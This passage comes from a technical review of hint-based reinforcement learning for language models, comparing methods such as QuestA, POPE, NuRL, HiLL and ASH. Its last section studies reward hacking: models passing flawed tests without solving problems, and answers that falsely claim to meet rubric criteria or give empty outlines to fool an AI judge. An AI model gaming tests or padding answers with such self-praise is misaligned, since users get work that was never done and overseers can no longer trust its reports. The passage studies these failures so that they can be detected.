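Li and colleagues explain the faster learning with a calculation. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each. It would need about 10,000 attempts to find both by itself, but only about 100 if the prompt supplies the first half. They also prove that the model then learns the solution, but their proof applies the update to the question without the hint. QuestA computes the update with the hint in the prompt, so the proof doesn't establish that the skill will carry over to questions without hints.

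*GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the length of the hint to the policy's failures. If all eight rollouts without a hint fail, it adds the first quarter of the solution to the prompt. If the policy keeps failing, the share rises to half and then to three quarters. GHPO gives no hints during the first 20 steps, when many answers fail only because they are in the wrong format.

Trained on 18,300 problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.9 over six benchmarks with GRPO and 44.2 with GHPO. A third run, which trained on easier problems first and then used a fixed 50% hint for difficult ones, averaged 42.2. This suggests that adjusting the hint length helps, but more than half of GHPO's lead over the fixed hint came from GPQA-Diamond, where scores are noisy. Late in GHPO training, about 60% of the problems in a batch still needed a hint.

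In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) choose how much of the solution's opening to reveal before training starts. For each problem, they try openings of several evenly spaced lengths and keep the shortest one that lets the untrained model solve the problem at least once. If none works, they pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contain these openings, and the other half are the same problems without them.

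They tested POPE on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with and without easier problems in the training set. The table gives the share of the hard problems the model solved within 16 attempts, and its average accuracy on two 2025 competitions, AIME and the harder Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT). All tests used plain prompts.

| Training problems | Hard problems, no hints | Hard problems, POPE | Competitions, no hints | Competitions, POPE |
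|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 32.9 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 23.8 | 38.9 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 25.1 | 36.4 | 49.5 | 51.2 |

POPE's gain on the competitions shrinks from 5.2 points to between 1 and 2 when the training set includes easier problems, much as SAGE's did.

Adding easy problems without hints made the model worse on the hard ones, which seems to contradict Prakash and Buvanesh's success with easier problems. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on problems that already yield rewards at the expense of the rest. In an experiment with one hard and one easy problem, the model learned the hard problem slightly faster if the easy one was similar and much slower if it wasn't. Prakash and Buvanesh used easier versions of the same task, which may be why their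 mixture helped.

The reference solutions worked as hints but not as examples to imitate. After supervised fine-tuning on the full solutions, the model solved only 12.4% of the hard problems within 16 attempts. Qu and colleagues think that copying solutions written in a style so different from the model's own disrupted its reasoning. When part of a solution is given as a hint, the model writes the rest itself, and RL never trains it to produce the reference text.

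The instruction given with the opening also affects the result. POPE tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. When Qu and colleagues also forbade restating or paraphrasing the opening, the model did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. They think revisiting the opening helps the model connect what it learned with the hint to steps it could reach alone.

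### Cues that leave out the solution

Openings require a full reference solution for every problem. The NuRL method, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, requires only the final answer:

1. The model receives the question and its answer and explains why the answer is correct.
2. A second prompt asks it to act as a tutor and turn the explanation into a short hint about the core concept, without steps, calculations or the answer.
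3. Ordinary GRPO training runs until progress stalls.
4. Training then continues with hints. When all eight plain rollouts fail, the policy writes eight more, seven with a hint and one without.

The unhinted rollout in the last step makes it less likely that every rollout in the group succeeds. For the remainder problem, such a hint would be something like the statement of Fermat's theorem.

Chen and colleagues compared the model's own cues with cues from OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks without hints.

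| Model | GRPO | Own cues | Cues from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3 | 80.1 | 80.7 |

The model's own cues produce modest gains of 0.8 to 1.8 points on all three models. These gains seem to depend on adding the cues only after ordinary training stalls. On MATH-500, Llama scored 56.9 with GRPO, 58.0 with late cues and 56.1 with cues from the start, even though both hinted runs gave cues only on problems where every rollout without a cue failed.

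Chen and colleagues also argue that hints let a model learn to solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Within 1,024 attempts per question, Llama solved 63.4% of GPQA-Diamond after GRPO and 95.2% after training with o4-mini's cues. But the questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing would almost always find the right option within 1,024 attempts. The higher figure shows that the model's answers became more varied, but it is only weak evidence that the model learned to solve new problems.

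In *HINT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) give a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the question and the answer and have it write the key insight as a single sentence, ideally under 20 words. The sentence must not contain any part of the answer or the numbers needed to calculate it. The policy sees this hint only after all its rollouts without it fail. Wang, Han and colleagues write that the update uses the prompt without the hint, but their printed formula includes the hint, so it is unclear which version produced their results.

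### Different kinds of hint on the same model

Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of hint in the same setup: an abstract cue, the first quarter of a solution's steps, a full explanation of the answer, and the answer alone. The model wrote the first three itself. Accuracy on new problems was highest with the cue and fell in the order listed. It was only slightly lower with the partial solution, but the answer alone severely harmed it.

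The prompt with the bare answer told the model to reason for itself and not accept the answer blindly. The model learned to repeat the answer anyway, because that was enough to earn the reward. The full explanations are harder to compare with the other hints because they replaced failed rollouts instead of appearing in the prompt. Their lower score may reflect how the training used them as well as how much they revealed.

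Wang, Han and colleagues compared their one-sentence cues with three methods based on partial solutions. One of these, BREAD, searches for a cut point at which some rollouts succeed and others fail. All the methods used the same 30,000 mathematics problems for training. The 72B model wrote both the cues and the reference solutions, so the differences in results don't come from using a stronger model to write one kind of hint.

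| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.0 | 58.2 | 19.7 |
| GHPO | 40.2 | 56.3 | 19.7 |
| QuestA | 38.5 | 55.9 | 19.5 |
| BREAD | 38.9 | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| HINT | 41.9 | 59.7 | 21.8 |

The short cues beat GRPO by about two points in mathematics on both models, while partial solutions mostly gave no benefit. On the 7B model, all three partial-solution methods also lowered accuracy outside mathematics. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' ranking, although more than half of HINT's lead in mathematics on the 7B model came from one benchmark, MATH-500.

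The test may have put partial solutions at a disadvantage. Wang, Han and colleagues had to write their own versions of QuestA and BREAD, and they describe QuestA as showing the first half of a solution, which did not help by itself in the original QuestA experiments. They also selected training problems that the 72B model solved in all four attempts. Partial solutions should be most useful on harder problems, where a short cue may not be enough.

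Wang, Han and colleagues suggest that partial solutions narrow the policy's exploration. On problems where the policy received no hint, its average entropy during training was 0.203 with GRPO, 0.198 with HINT and 0.141 with GHPO. GHPO's partial solutions seem to have made the policy less varied even when they were absent from the prompt. Wang, Han and colleagues also report that the 7B model used HINT's short cues successfully 34% more often than the 3B model did, and conclude that HINT works better on larger models. But its gains over GRPO were about the same for both models, which doesn't support this conclusion.

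GHPO's lead over GRPO varies considerably with the experimental setup. Both Liu and colleagues and Wang, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and used four of the same mathematics benchmarks. On those four, GHPO's average lead was 1.9 and 2.4 points in two experiments by Liu and colleagues, but only 0.2 in the comparison by Wang, Han and colleagues. The two groups used different training problems and reference solutions, among other things.

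The headline gains in different papers are even less comparable. QuestA's ten-point gain is over the model before training. POPE's gain of nearly ten points is on the hard problems used in training, with 16 attempts at each. NuRL's gains of under two points are over a fully trained GRPO model on new problems. These differences make the numbers a poor guide to which kind of hint works best.

### Hints from the policy and from stronger models

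In NuRL, hints from o4-mini added between 0.6 and 1.8 points more than the model's own hints, perhaps partly because they were more specific. In one problem, a line cuts a chord from a circle of radius 1, and the solver needs the probability that the chord is short enough. The model's own hint suggested using the relationship between the chord's length and the line's distance from the center, while o4-mini's hint gave formulas for both quantities. Hints from a stronger model can thus help more while also revealing more, so abstractness alone does not determine a hint's quality.

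If a reference solution is available, the policy can also write its own plans, as in Liao and colleagues' method. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a separate hint writer, which is given both the policy's failed attempt and a reference solution.

Hints that the policy writes cost less and stay close to its own way of reasoning. But a model that can't solve a problem may also give a false explanation of why the answer is correct, which could make the hint misleading. A misleading hint would usually waste rollouts without rewarding wrong answers, because the verifier still checks the result.

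The policy's past attempts can also serve as hints. Zhang, Nie and colleagues describe several methods that save successful rollouts and reuse their openings on later attempts at the same problem. These methods can't help with a problem the policy has never solved. Failure-Prefix, by contrast, is for problems that have become too easy. It starts the policy from the opening of a rare failed attempt, which makes new failures more likely, so a group of attempts that would all have succeeded can include some failures.

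### How much to reveal

More help does not reliably make a model more successful, even before any training. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct the opening of another model's long reasoning on competition problems and extended it one stretch at a time. On 68–75% of the problems, the model could succeed with a certain amount of help and then fail with more. Fan and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can introduce distractions and that a few pivotal steps matter more than length. Most of the problems that needed help became solvable within the first 25 stretches.

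Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of success at each of ten further hint lengths, and the attempts are independent, it will fail at least once on 65% of problems even if the extra text does no harm. The experiment tested prompts on a fixed model, and Fan and colleagues used the results to build data for supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In QuestA's larger test, the average success rate rose with every increase in the share revealed. Longer openings therefore seem to help on average, even if they often fail on individual problems.

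A hint can raise the success rate during training and still reduce how much the model learns. Wang, Han and colleagues found that giving Qwen2.5-7B partial solutions quickly raised its training reward while its accuracy on MATH-500 stagnated, and that more detailed hints did not necessarily improve the result. In ADHint, Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the harm from longer hints to very high rewards on hinted rollouts, which bias the update. These results all come from small open models, and the best share of the solution to reveal probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

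Baidu used hints to train a much larger commercial model, ERNIE 5.0. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding the first part of a worked response's thinking to the question and reducing the share shown as training proceeds:

share shown = p₀ × e^(−γ × t × s)

Here p₀ is the initial share, t is the training step, s is the model's initial success rate on the problem, and γ sets how quickly the hint shrinks. With made-up values of p₀ = 50% and γ = 0.01, the schedule would be:

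| Initial success rate | Share shown at step 0 | At step 500 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Baidu's use of this method shows that hints are practical in training a large model, but not how much they improved ERNIE 5.0. Under the formula, if the model never solved a problem at the start, s is zero and the hint never gets shorter, however much the model improves. The model would then never practice that problem without help unless the training set also included the plain version.

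## Whether the skill remains when the hint is removed

A policy that earns reward with a hint in the prompt may learn to use hints without learning to solve problems without them. For example, if the prompt states Fermat's little theorem, training teaches the policy to apply the theorem but not to come up with it. This concern is greatest for methods like SAGE that keep the hint in the prompt when updating the policy.

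Comparing the trained model's results with and without the hint can give a different impression from comparing its results without the hint to those of ordinary training. Suppose a model solves 40% of new problems after ordinary RLVR. After training with hints, it solves 80% with a hint and 45% without one. The hint still helps a great deal, adding 35 points, but the model is also 5 points better on the plain prompt than it would have been after ordinary training. The gap between results with and without the added text was small with MeRF, whose rules contain no information about the solution, but it can be large with hints.

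### The gap after training with partial solutions

In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with QuestA, then tested both models on the training problems with and without the hint. Removing the hint lowered pass@8 by 27.34 percentage points for the 1.7B model and 10.83 for the 4B model. The paper prints these drops with a percent sign, but it uses that sign for percentage points, as when it gives the difference between 39.50 and 37.53 as 1.97%.

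These gaps combine the effect of training with the help that the hint itself provides. Half a solution makes a problem much easier even for a model that has never trained with hints, as the original QuestA experiments showed. Le and colleagues do not report the gap for their models before training or after GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gap the training caused.

Accuracy on new problems is more informative. Groups in which every rollout failed were much rarer with QuestA than with GRPO. Yet on plain prompts, QuestA's average pass@8 over four competition benchmarks was slightly lower than GRPO's for both Qwen models (34.8 against 35.7 and 49.9 against 50.5) and slightly higher for two Llama models. The restored learning signal therefore brought little or no benefit once the hint was removed.

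Le and colleagues did not test QuestA's full schedule. They describe QuestA as showing the first half of the solution, and they trained for about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 problems in batches of 128). The original QuestA run switched to shorter hints after 100 steps, and its gain from hints depended on that switch.

### Replacing the hint with a steering vector

Le and colleagues propose a method called Activation Steering for Hinting (ASH), which gives the model a substitute for the hint that remains available after training. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. ASH adds one fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to every activation at the middle layer. Each training step has three parts:

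1. The policy writes four responses with the first half of the solution in the prompt and four without it.
2. The optimizer adjusts v so that, under the plain prompt, the hinted responses become more probable relative to the plain ones.
3. GRPO updates the policy on both groups, with separate advantages and each group's own prompt.

For the second part, let Δ(y) be the amount by which adding v raises the log probability of response y under the plain prompt. The loss for one pair of responses is

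loss = −log σ(β[Δ(y_hinted) − Δ(y_plain)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as v favors the hinted response more strongly. It doesn't depend on whether either response is correct, because v is supposed to capture how hints change the model's behavior in general. Because the same v is used for every problem, it can't store the solution to any particular one.

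On the training problems, removing the hint lowered the pass@8 of ASH models by 21.33 points at 1.7B and 8.13 points at 4B, somewhat less than it did for QuestA models. Adding the vector recovered 11.11 and 4.51 points, about half of each loss. The next table gives average pass@8 on the four competition benchmarks without hints.

| Model | GRPO | ASH without the vector | ASH with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
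| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.7 | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.3 | 30.5 | 35.2 |

ASH beats GRPO by 3.8 to 5.9 points with the vector, but by between almost nothing and 2 points without it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the vector, which is evidence that the policy's own parameters learned little from the hints beyond what GRPO would have taught them. This is not an obstacle in practice, because a developer can ship the vector with the model.

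It is less clear what the vector contains. Le and colleagues trained it only on mathematics, but it also raised the two Qwen models' pass@8 by 9.1 and 7.2 points on a logic benchmark and by 2.6 and 3.0 points on programming. They conclude that it steers the model toward better reasoning in general. They did not compare it with any other steering vector added to a GRPO-trained model, so a vector trained without hints might give some of the same gain.

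The vector can also lead the model to a wrong answer. One problem asks for the smallest base b in which the numeral 777 is a fourth power. With the vector, the 4B model correctly found that b is 18 and the number is 2,401, but gave 2,401 as its answer instead of 18. Le and colleagues suspect that a single vector has too little capacity to suit every problem.

### Training a second model to write better hints

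Another approach is to choose hints whose benefit is more likely to last after they are removed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* introduced HiLL, which trains a second model to write hints while the policy learns to solve problems. The hint writer starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When all eight of the policy's rollouts without a hint fail, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The policy then writes eight rollouts with each hint.

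A hint scores well if it produces a mixed group and the correct rollouts depend little on it. HiLL measures this dependence by hint reliance. For a response y to problem x with hint h, reliance is

ρ(y) = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

where π(y | x, h) is the probability of the whole response with the hint in the prompt and π(y | x) is its probability without it. If the response is equally likely either way, ρ is 0. If the hint makes it 20 times as likely, ρ is about 3. HiLL averages this over the correct rollouts and divides each rollout's reliance by its length in tokens. The hint's reward is

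R(h) = u(p_h) × e^(−r/T)

Here p_h is the success rate with the hint, u(p_h) is the chance of a mixed group, r is the average reliance per token (or 0 if that is negative), and T is 0.3. With made-up numbers, a hint that half the rollouts use successfully, with r = 0.3, scores 0.99 × 0.37 = 0.37. A vaguer hint that only one in eight uses successfully, with r = 0.03, scores higher, at 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.59.

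Hints that give away the answer or a key calculation are supposed to earn −0.2. The policy then trains on the rollouts from the highest-scoring hint, which stays in the prompt during the update. The hint writer trains on all four scores.

### What the bound on hint reliance shows

The case for penalizing reliance rests on a short proof. Rearranging the definition gives

π(y | x) = π(y | x, h) × e^(−ρ(y))

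Adding this up over all correct responses gives p, the success rate without the hint, on the left. The right side becomes p_h times the average of e^(−ρ(y)) over correct hinted responses. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

where ρ now means the average reliance of correct hinted responses. If half the hinted rollouts succeed and ρ is 3, then p is at least 0.5 × e^(−3), or about 0.025. With lower reliance, the guaranteed success rate is higher.

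The inequality is correct, but it guarantees only that the policy before the update can solve the problem at least 2.5% of the time without the hint. Learning from the hinted rollouts may not raise that figure. To support this further step, the paper argues that training on a response is more likely to help the plain policy if the plain policy could plausibly have written it. That is reasonable, and the corrected updates in Off-Context GRPO rest on a similar idea, since an exact correction multiplies a rollout's weight by e^(−ρ). HiLL is instead designed to avoid hints that produce high-reliance rollouts, and it gives the remaining rollouts full weight.

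The bound also requires the reliance ρ to be at least log(p_h/p), so a hint can't be both very helpful and free of reliance. For example, a hint that raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 must have a reliance of at least 3.9. Because penalizing reliance also penalizes help, the reward needs the term for mixed groups to balance the penalty.

The guarantee is almost uninformative for long responses because reliance adds up over tokens. If a correct 1,000-token response averages 0.05 per token, its total reliance is 50. With p_h at 0.5, the bound then guarantees a success rate of only about 10^(−22). Le and colleagues prove a bound for ASH with a similar weakness. The average reward with the hint and the average reward with the vector can differ by at most √(2D), where D measures how far apart the two distributions of responses are. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is uninformative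 once D reaches 0.5, which is an average of only 0.0005 per token over 1,000 tokens.

HiLL's training reward avoids such extreme numbers by using reliance per token, but the proof doesn't cover that quantity. Putting a per-token value of 0.05 into the formula would give a plain success rate of at least 48%. At that rate, all eight plain rollouts would fail less than 1% of the time, yet HiLL gives hints only on problems where all eight have failed. Reliance per token is a heuristic for comparing hints, and its usefulness has to be tested experimentally.

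Dividing by length can also hide a decisive hint. Suppose the hint makes one crucial token 20 times as likely and leaves the other 999 unchanged. The total reliance is 3, which cuts the guaranteed success rate by 95%, but the reliance per token is 0.003, which lowers the hint's reward by only 1%.

One of the paper's examples suggests that this matters. The problem gives the four sides of a trapezoid and asks for its shorter diagonal, which is exactly 25. HiLL's hint pointed to a useful triangle but also mentioned a result "just above 25". The paper presents this as a conceptual hint, although it nearly gives the answer.

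### HiLL's results

The table shows average accuracy on plain prompts. The mathematics score covers six benchmarks, and the other score averages GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
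| HiLL without the reliance term | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

In mathematics, HiLL beats GRPO by 2.7 and 3.1 points and SAGE by 0.7 and 1.9. The GRPO and SAGE scores come from earlier experiments by Liao and colleagues that used the same training problems. HiLL's scores come from the checkpoint with the best accuracy, which probably inflates them slightly.

The comparison between the two versions of HiLL is more useful, because they differ only in the reward for the hint writer. Without the reliance term, HiLL does about as well as SAGE. Adding the term improves mathematics scores by 0.9 and 1.5 points, and on the Llama model it helps at each of three values of T. The heuristic therefore seems to work despite its weak connection to the proof, although the gains are modest and the evidence comes from two small models.

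Without the reliance term, reliance climbed steadily during training, and the hints were longer and contained more mathematics. In one problem, a segment of length 1 slides along the x-axis, and the solver must find the path of the point where two lines through its ends meet. The hint from the version without the term used 108 words to set up coordinates and equations, and 38% of rollouts succeeded. HiLL's 18-word hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and 13% succeeded.

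Some of the measured reliance on a hint comes from phrases that mention the hint. HiLL puts the hint directly after the question because an introduction such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the policy to begin with phrases like "Given the hint". These phrases are improbable when the prompt has no hint, so they raise measured reliance without affecting the mathematics. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked similar phrases with a keyword detector. During training, they became more common in answers written with privileged text in the prompt, but not meaningfully more common in answers written without it. Penalizing them made no noticeable difference to performance.

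A HiLL training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on the Llama model and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, which needed fewer hints.

Le and colleagues tested HiLL independently, running it on four models as a baseline for ASH. HiLL's average pass@8 on the competition benchmarks was 1.9 to 3.8 points above GRPO's and 1.0 to 1.9 above SAGE's. ASH scored about two points higher than HiLL with its vector, but below both HiLL and SAGE without it. HiLL therefore did better than ASH in these tests for a developer who wants the skill in the policy itself.

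### Whether learning with a hint improves solving without one

While reliance describes individual responses, *Teach to Learn* (2026) examined the updates in training runs of Qwen3-8B. Each update moves the model's parameters in a direction called the gradient. If the gradients from hinted and unhinted rollouts are separated by an angle θ, a small step along the hinted gradient improves the unhinted objective in proportion to cos θ. The improvement is largest at 0° and half as large at 60°, and at 90° the step has no immediate effect on solving problems without hints.

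The angle between the gradients from hinted and plain problems was often close to 90° in the first 50 steps, which suggests that learning to solve problems with hints did little to improve solving problems without them. But the two gradients came from different problems, since only problems on which every plain rollout failed received hints. Noisy gradients from two separate batches of plain problems could also be nearly perpendicular, so showing that the hints were responsible would require a comparison with that angle.

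A second experiment measured accuracy on plain prompts directly. Giving several hints for each failed problem made the model improve faster at first, but its accuracy later declined. With one hint per problem, it improved more slowly but kept improving.

The proposed remedy, HATCH, reduces the weight of hinted rollouts as plain ones become informative. The weight depends on the fraction of problems where every plain rollout fails, out of those where at least one fails. If all plain rollouts fail on 60% of problems and some fail on another 20%, this fraction is 0.75. If the two shares later reverse, it falls to 0.25. HATCH beat the best competing method by 1.0 point on Llama-3.2-1B, 2.8 on Qwen3-1.7B and 4.3 on Qwen3-8B. It also trains the policy to write its own hints, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

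Withdrawing hints during training is meant to help the model solve problems without them. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model splits each solution into steps and rates their importance. Hard problems start with up to three of the most important steps as hints. Each time the policy has practiced a problem twice, the problem loses its least important remaining hint. Tested on prompts without hints, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 55.5 before training, 60.8 after training with hints throughout, and 62.6 after training in which the hints were withdrawn.

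The result is mixed evidence for Fang and colleagues' view that the model did not learn to depend on hints. Most of the improvement survived even when the model never practiced its hinted problems without help, but keeping the hints lowered the score by 1.8 points, as one would expect from some dependence.

### Transfer to more distant problems

A model can keep a skill on the problems it trained on and still fail to apply it elsewhere. To test how far learning extends from each training problem, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive-programming problems and tested it on increasingly distant tasks. In one training problem, a girl crosses a maze in which cells turn to lava and back. A close variant requires the same program in C++ instead of Python. A more distant one turns the maze into a railway with segments that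 close and reopen, but the required program is the same. The next tasks are different problems that need the same family of algorithm, and the most distant are problems chosen without any deliberate connection.

The experiment compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that added a hint to the training problem, either pseudocode or the key idea. To separate memorization from transfer, the comparison used checkpoints that solved the training problems equally often, about 60% of the time. The last column adds an earlier GRPO checkpoint. All figures are percentages of attempts solved.

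| Test problems | Untrained | GRPO, step 170 | Pseudocode hint, step 70 | Key-idea hint, step 60 | GRPO, step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 26 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 41 |
| Same problem in C++ | 24 | 54 | 57 | 56 | 34 |
| Same program, new story | 29 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Same family of algorithm | 24 | 33 | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| No deliberate connection | 22 | 35 | 27 | 29 | 29 |

Hints let the model fit the training problems in less than half the steps, and transfer to close variants was about the same. But on the two most distant sets, the hinted models scored 6 to 11 points lower than GRPO. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that hints make successful attempts easier to find but make what the model learns more specific to the training problems.

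Comparing the models at equal levels of memorization introduces a confound, because the GRPO model had trained for more than twice as many steps. At step 60, GRPO scored almost the same as the key-idea model on the distant sets, although the key-idea model was far ahead on the training problems. The hints may therefore have sped up memorization without harming anything else, and the broader skill may have needed more training.

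Later checkpoints give some evidence of real harm. At step 110, the key-idea model scored 21 on problems from the same family, while the GRPO model scored 33 at step 120. Both scored 30 on unconnected problems. With 64 problems in each set, a score near 30 can have a standard error of almost 6 points, so the 12-point difference is suggestive but could be partly due to chance.

Gains on mathematics benchmarks, however, suggest that hints do not always narrow what a model learns. Benchmark problems are new to the model, so they correspond to the two distant sets rather than the close variants. On these problems, HiLL and SAGE beat GRPO after the same number of training steps.

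Different training conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. HiLL and SAGE used 15,000 problems and trained the policy on each one about four times. The programming study trained the policy on all 64 of its problems at every step, which encourages memorization. The model could also already solve those problems within eight attempts, so hints were less necessary. SAGE and HiLL give hints only when every plain rollout fails. The programming study describes no such condition and no schedule for withdrawing the hints, and constant hints had already proved harmful in the Guide-GRPO experiments.

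*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) tested hints where rewards were much rarer, using a 2-billion-parameter model that answers mathematics questions about images. At the start of training, 85–97% of GRPO groups contained no correct answer. The hint was the opening of a reference solution. It appeared in 95% of rollouts at first and in 5% by step 300, and the last 200 steps used no hints. On DynaMath, a benchmark that shares no problems with the source of the training set, three versions of this method scored between 30.8 and 32.9, compared with 27.5 for GRPO and 25.8 before training. Each version had only one run, and the lead over GRPO was 16 to 26 problems out of 477.

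In an earlier round of the same project, about 77% of groups failed completely at first, but GRPO without hints soon reduced this to roughly 30%. Training with hints gave no advantage in that round, with scores of 31.0 and 32.6 against 33.9 for GRPO alone. The benefit of hints on plain prompts seems to depend on whether ordinary training would have stalled.

Whether hint-trained models appear better or worse than GRPO can depend on the test. Fu had long used a set of 319 problems to check general ability, and the three hint-trained models scored 15.7 to 21.3 on it, below GRPO's 27.6. But 69% of those problems were four-option geometry questions on which every model scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Across the study's eleven training methods, those that scored higher on this set tended to score lower on DynaMath (rank correlation −0.74). Scores on the hardest problems from the training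 source predicted DynaMath scores much better (0.89), and the hint-trained models beat GRPO by more than 10 points on those problems.

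## How added text can encourage or conceal gaming

Text in the training prompt does not change the reward function, but it can lead the policy to an existing weakness in the verifier. It can also make a training run look more successful than it is. How this happens depends on whether the text describes the reward, lists criteria or helps with the problem.

### Descriptions that reveal what the verifier leaves unchecked

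Suppose the task is to write a program, the verifier runs three tests, and the prompt includes the line "Your program scores 1 point if it passes the three tests below." The line is true, but it also implies that no other input affects the score, so a program that handles only those three cases would earn the point.

The policy can learn such a shortcut only if some rollout uses it. If one rollout in 1,000 finds the shortcut by chance, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it. If the description raises the rate to one in ten, 57% of groups will. An accurate description of a flawed reward could therefore help the policy learn to game it, in the same way that a hint helps the policy learn to solve a hard problem.

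*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, suggests that whether a model is looking for flaws strongly affects whether it learns to exploit them. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flawed verifier, plus a secure verifier. Each problem contained enough information to work out the flaw in principle, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. Qwen3 models trained against the flawed verifiers learned to game them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

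The Qwen models thus already had clues to the flaws but made little use of them until instructed to. This is mildly reassuring about neutral descriptions, although a plainly stated scoring rule is easier to exploit than a clue hidden in a log. The pattern also may not hold for other models. EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of flaw and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited flaws in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

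A larger model quickly learned to game tests when the prompt described how. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the system prompt described ways to pass them without solving the problem. By the end of training, at 24 steps, the runs that picked up gaming did it in nearly every response. Some versions of the model had first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as acceptable. These learned faster and more reliably, with nearly every run gaming after 10 to 15 steps. The documents both described the shortcuts and approved of them, so either could explain the difference. The experiment varied how the model regarded gaming but kept the description of the flaws in the prompt, so it can't show how much the prompt's description contributed.

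Instructions can lead a model to game its reward even when its parameters never change. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used an optimizer that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its reward. When the reward functions had loopholes, the optimized instructions came to describe the gaming in plain language. Deleting those passages before testing improved the model's behavior and kept the legitimate gains. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy that learns a shortcut while a description is in its prompt stores the shortcut in its parameters, so deleting the description may not remove it.

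### Criteria that become text to echo

In the burn example, one criterion was whether the answer explains when to see a doctor. An answer can meet this criterion by listing the warning signs. A careless judge may also accept an answer that lists none but includes the sentence "This answer explains when to see a doctor".

The best evidence that judges reward such sentences comes from models that never saw the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small student model for reinforcement learning with rubric scores. In both, a larger teacher model saw the rubric and the student saw only the question. In the baseline, the student imitated the teacher's complete answers. In the alternative, on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

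After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers and 1.7% of the alternative's for phrases such as claims to meet the rubric. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers under instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the alternative's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

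One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline's answer stated that it contained the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The alternative's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The phrases may have come from the teacher, which was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. If some of its answers still contained self-praise, the student could have learned this by imitation, and reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the habit whenever it fooled the judge. In a second baseline run without the instruction to maximize the score, the model gamed the judge in a different way. It increasingly wrote outlines that told the reader to provide an example or discuss a topic, without doing either. A rule for spotting outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers,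 and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

This kind of gaming also weakens the learning signal. In 41.2% of the first baseline's groups, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric score no longer distinguished real answers from empty ones.

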